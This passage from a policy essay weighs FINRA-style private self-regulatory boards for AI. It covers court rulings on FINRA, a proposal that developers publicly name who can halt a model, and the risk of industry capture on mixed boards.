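The government does not choose FINRA's governors, and so far this has mattered in court. In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington, Beryl Howell, rejected most of a constitutional challenge by the brokerage Alpine Securities. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held FINRA to be a private body whose officers do not need presidential appointment. The law is not settled, and Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags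 jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes another case, in which an appeals court ruled for the regulators in June but raised doubts about whether they can penalise people without a jury.

Howell's reasoning supports Thomas less than her result does. She rejected the claim that Congress had given away too much power, because FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC", and the president can now probably dismiss the SEC's members. Likewise, a president who could not dismiss a private AI board could still have its supervisor reject the board's rules. Securities law also lets the SEC remove a FINRA governor who wilfully abuses the position or fails without good reason to enforce the rules, and Congress might copy that provision. A private board would still slow down a president who wanted to interfere. The White House dismissed a nuclear commissioner by email, but the supervisor would have to overrule a private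 board in a formal decision that a court could review.

Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the more a private body can punish people, the more government supervision courts will require, and that this supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA could not use a fast procedure to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

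Review can also take years. In *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), the US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina recounts how FINRA barred a broker for life and fined him and his firm. He appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred until December 2023, when the SEC lifted the ban and sent part of the case back. An AI company barred for that long would have missed several generations of models.

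Frazier would split the work among several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk and answering to the federal agency with expertise in that field. These bodies would test models and develop methods, while government kept the power to punish a company or block a release. He acknowledges that developers might look for the most lenient body, so he wants a common federal minimum standard.

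### A board that only judges answers

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a body with no power over companies at all. They want every developer, and those who fund, regulate or use its systems, to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is answerable if a decision goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
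3. What will the organisation do if AI systems start developing new ones too quickly for people to review?

An acceptable answer must name a person and give a date and a number that others could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation, or state that there has been none. The body would publish each answer, judge whether it met these requirements, and print the company's reply unchanged. It would not test models or certify them as safe.

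The body would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety, public health, investment and law. No company or fund under its judgement would have a seat. Members would serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Companies and investors would pay into a common pool, with no contributor providing more than 20%. If nobody had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve.

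The proposal does not say who would choose the first members, though such a body is easiest to influence at that stage. The 20% limit also means that the body needs at least five contributors, so one willing company could not start it alone. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they might gain if the idea spread.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their proposed body to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges say publicly whether a proposed law is sound but cannot stop it. The Swedish government must submit most important bills to the council, while an AI company could decline to answer the new body. This barely meets Bovens's test of accountability, since nobody has to come forward. But the body would be cheap, and it could tell investors and customers which companies had named a person able to stop a model. Rosenbacke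 and colleagues describe it as a start, to be followed by contracts and laws that give an outsider real power to stop a model.

| | Who appoints | Who can remove | Who pays | What it can compel | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Its member groups and a nominating committee | Its member groups | Domain businesses | Compliance with its contracts | Arbitrators; member groups on budgets |
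| Meta's Oversight Board | The board itself | Trustees, for misconduct | Meta | Removal or return of a post | Nobody on posts; Meta can reject advice |
| International accounting board | Trustees | Trustees | Companies, accounting firms and public bodies | Nothing directly | Any country that rejects a standard |
| FINRA | Member firms and the board | The board; the SEC for serious faults | Member firms | Compliance, fines and expulsion | The SEC, then the courts |
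| Body in *Who Can Say No?* | Not stated | Other members | Companies and investors, through a pool | Nothing | Nobody, but the company's reply appears beside each judgement |

### Does wide membership make a board legitimate?

Having a seat on a mixed board is different from having influence, although the case for such boards rests heavily on the idea that people will accept decisions if everyone affected has a seat. European standard-setting shows the difference. Under the AI Act, a developer of a high-risk system who follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal duties, so the people who draft the standards have more practical influence than the advisory forum. *Harmonising AI* (2021) called for a way to ensure "meaningful, substantive participation" by those defending human rights. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against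 business lobbying, counted 143 members of the drafting committee, of whom about 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Companies pay their engineers to attend such meetings for years, while a charity may have only one person who understands the subject and may need that person for other work.

Public seats on an AI board would be particularly hard to fill. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. FINRA's public governors must have no material business relationship with the industry. A similar rule would be hard to apply to an AI board because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one.

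When a board decides by consensus, every group has a veto, but it is worth more to groups that are content with what happens if there is no agreement. In 2014 the US Commerce Department brought companies and privacy groups together to write a code of conduct for facial recognition. Nine privacy groups walked out in June 2015 because the companies would not agree that a business should need permission even to identify a stranger on a public street. Those who stayed finished a code the next year. Blocking an agreement gained the privacy groups nothing, because without one the companies could carry on as before. An AI board that needed consensus to restrict a model would favour developers in the same way. If developers instead needed the board's consensus to release a model, the public's representatives would have the stronger veto.

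Some members eventually conclude that their presence mainly helps the companies' reputation. In 2020, the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded. Access Now said it had found no evidence that the partnership had changed how those companies behaved.

Defenders of these boards reply that most of these faults can be fixed. A board can decide by majority vote, pay its public members properly and publish dissents. Even an outvoted member sees drafts and evidence that would otherwise stay private, and can warn others. Companies may also follow rules more willingly when their own engineers have helped make them workable.

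Excluding the public from a board would not make it more trusted. Nguyen and colleagues think people would distrust a board that measured only what companies and security agencies feared, while nobody examined AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. They also expect allied governments to hesitate to accept standards from an industry-funded American body.

These replies are persuasive for boards that write standards or publish judgements, because a regulator can reject a bad standard and readers can ignore a bad judgement. They are weaker for a board that decides whether a model may stay on the market. If its majority wrongly cleared a model and people died, voters could not remove the members, who would owe their seats to the companies and to one another. Congress could let the board draft the tests and give it the right to publish every result, but leave the order to halt a model to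 an official who has to defend that order before Congress and a court.
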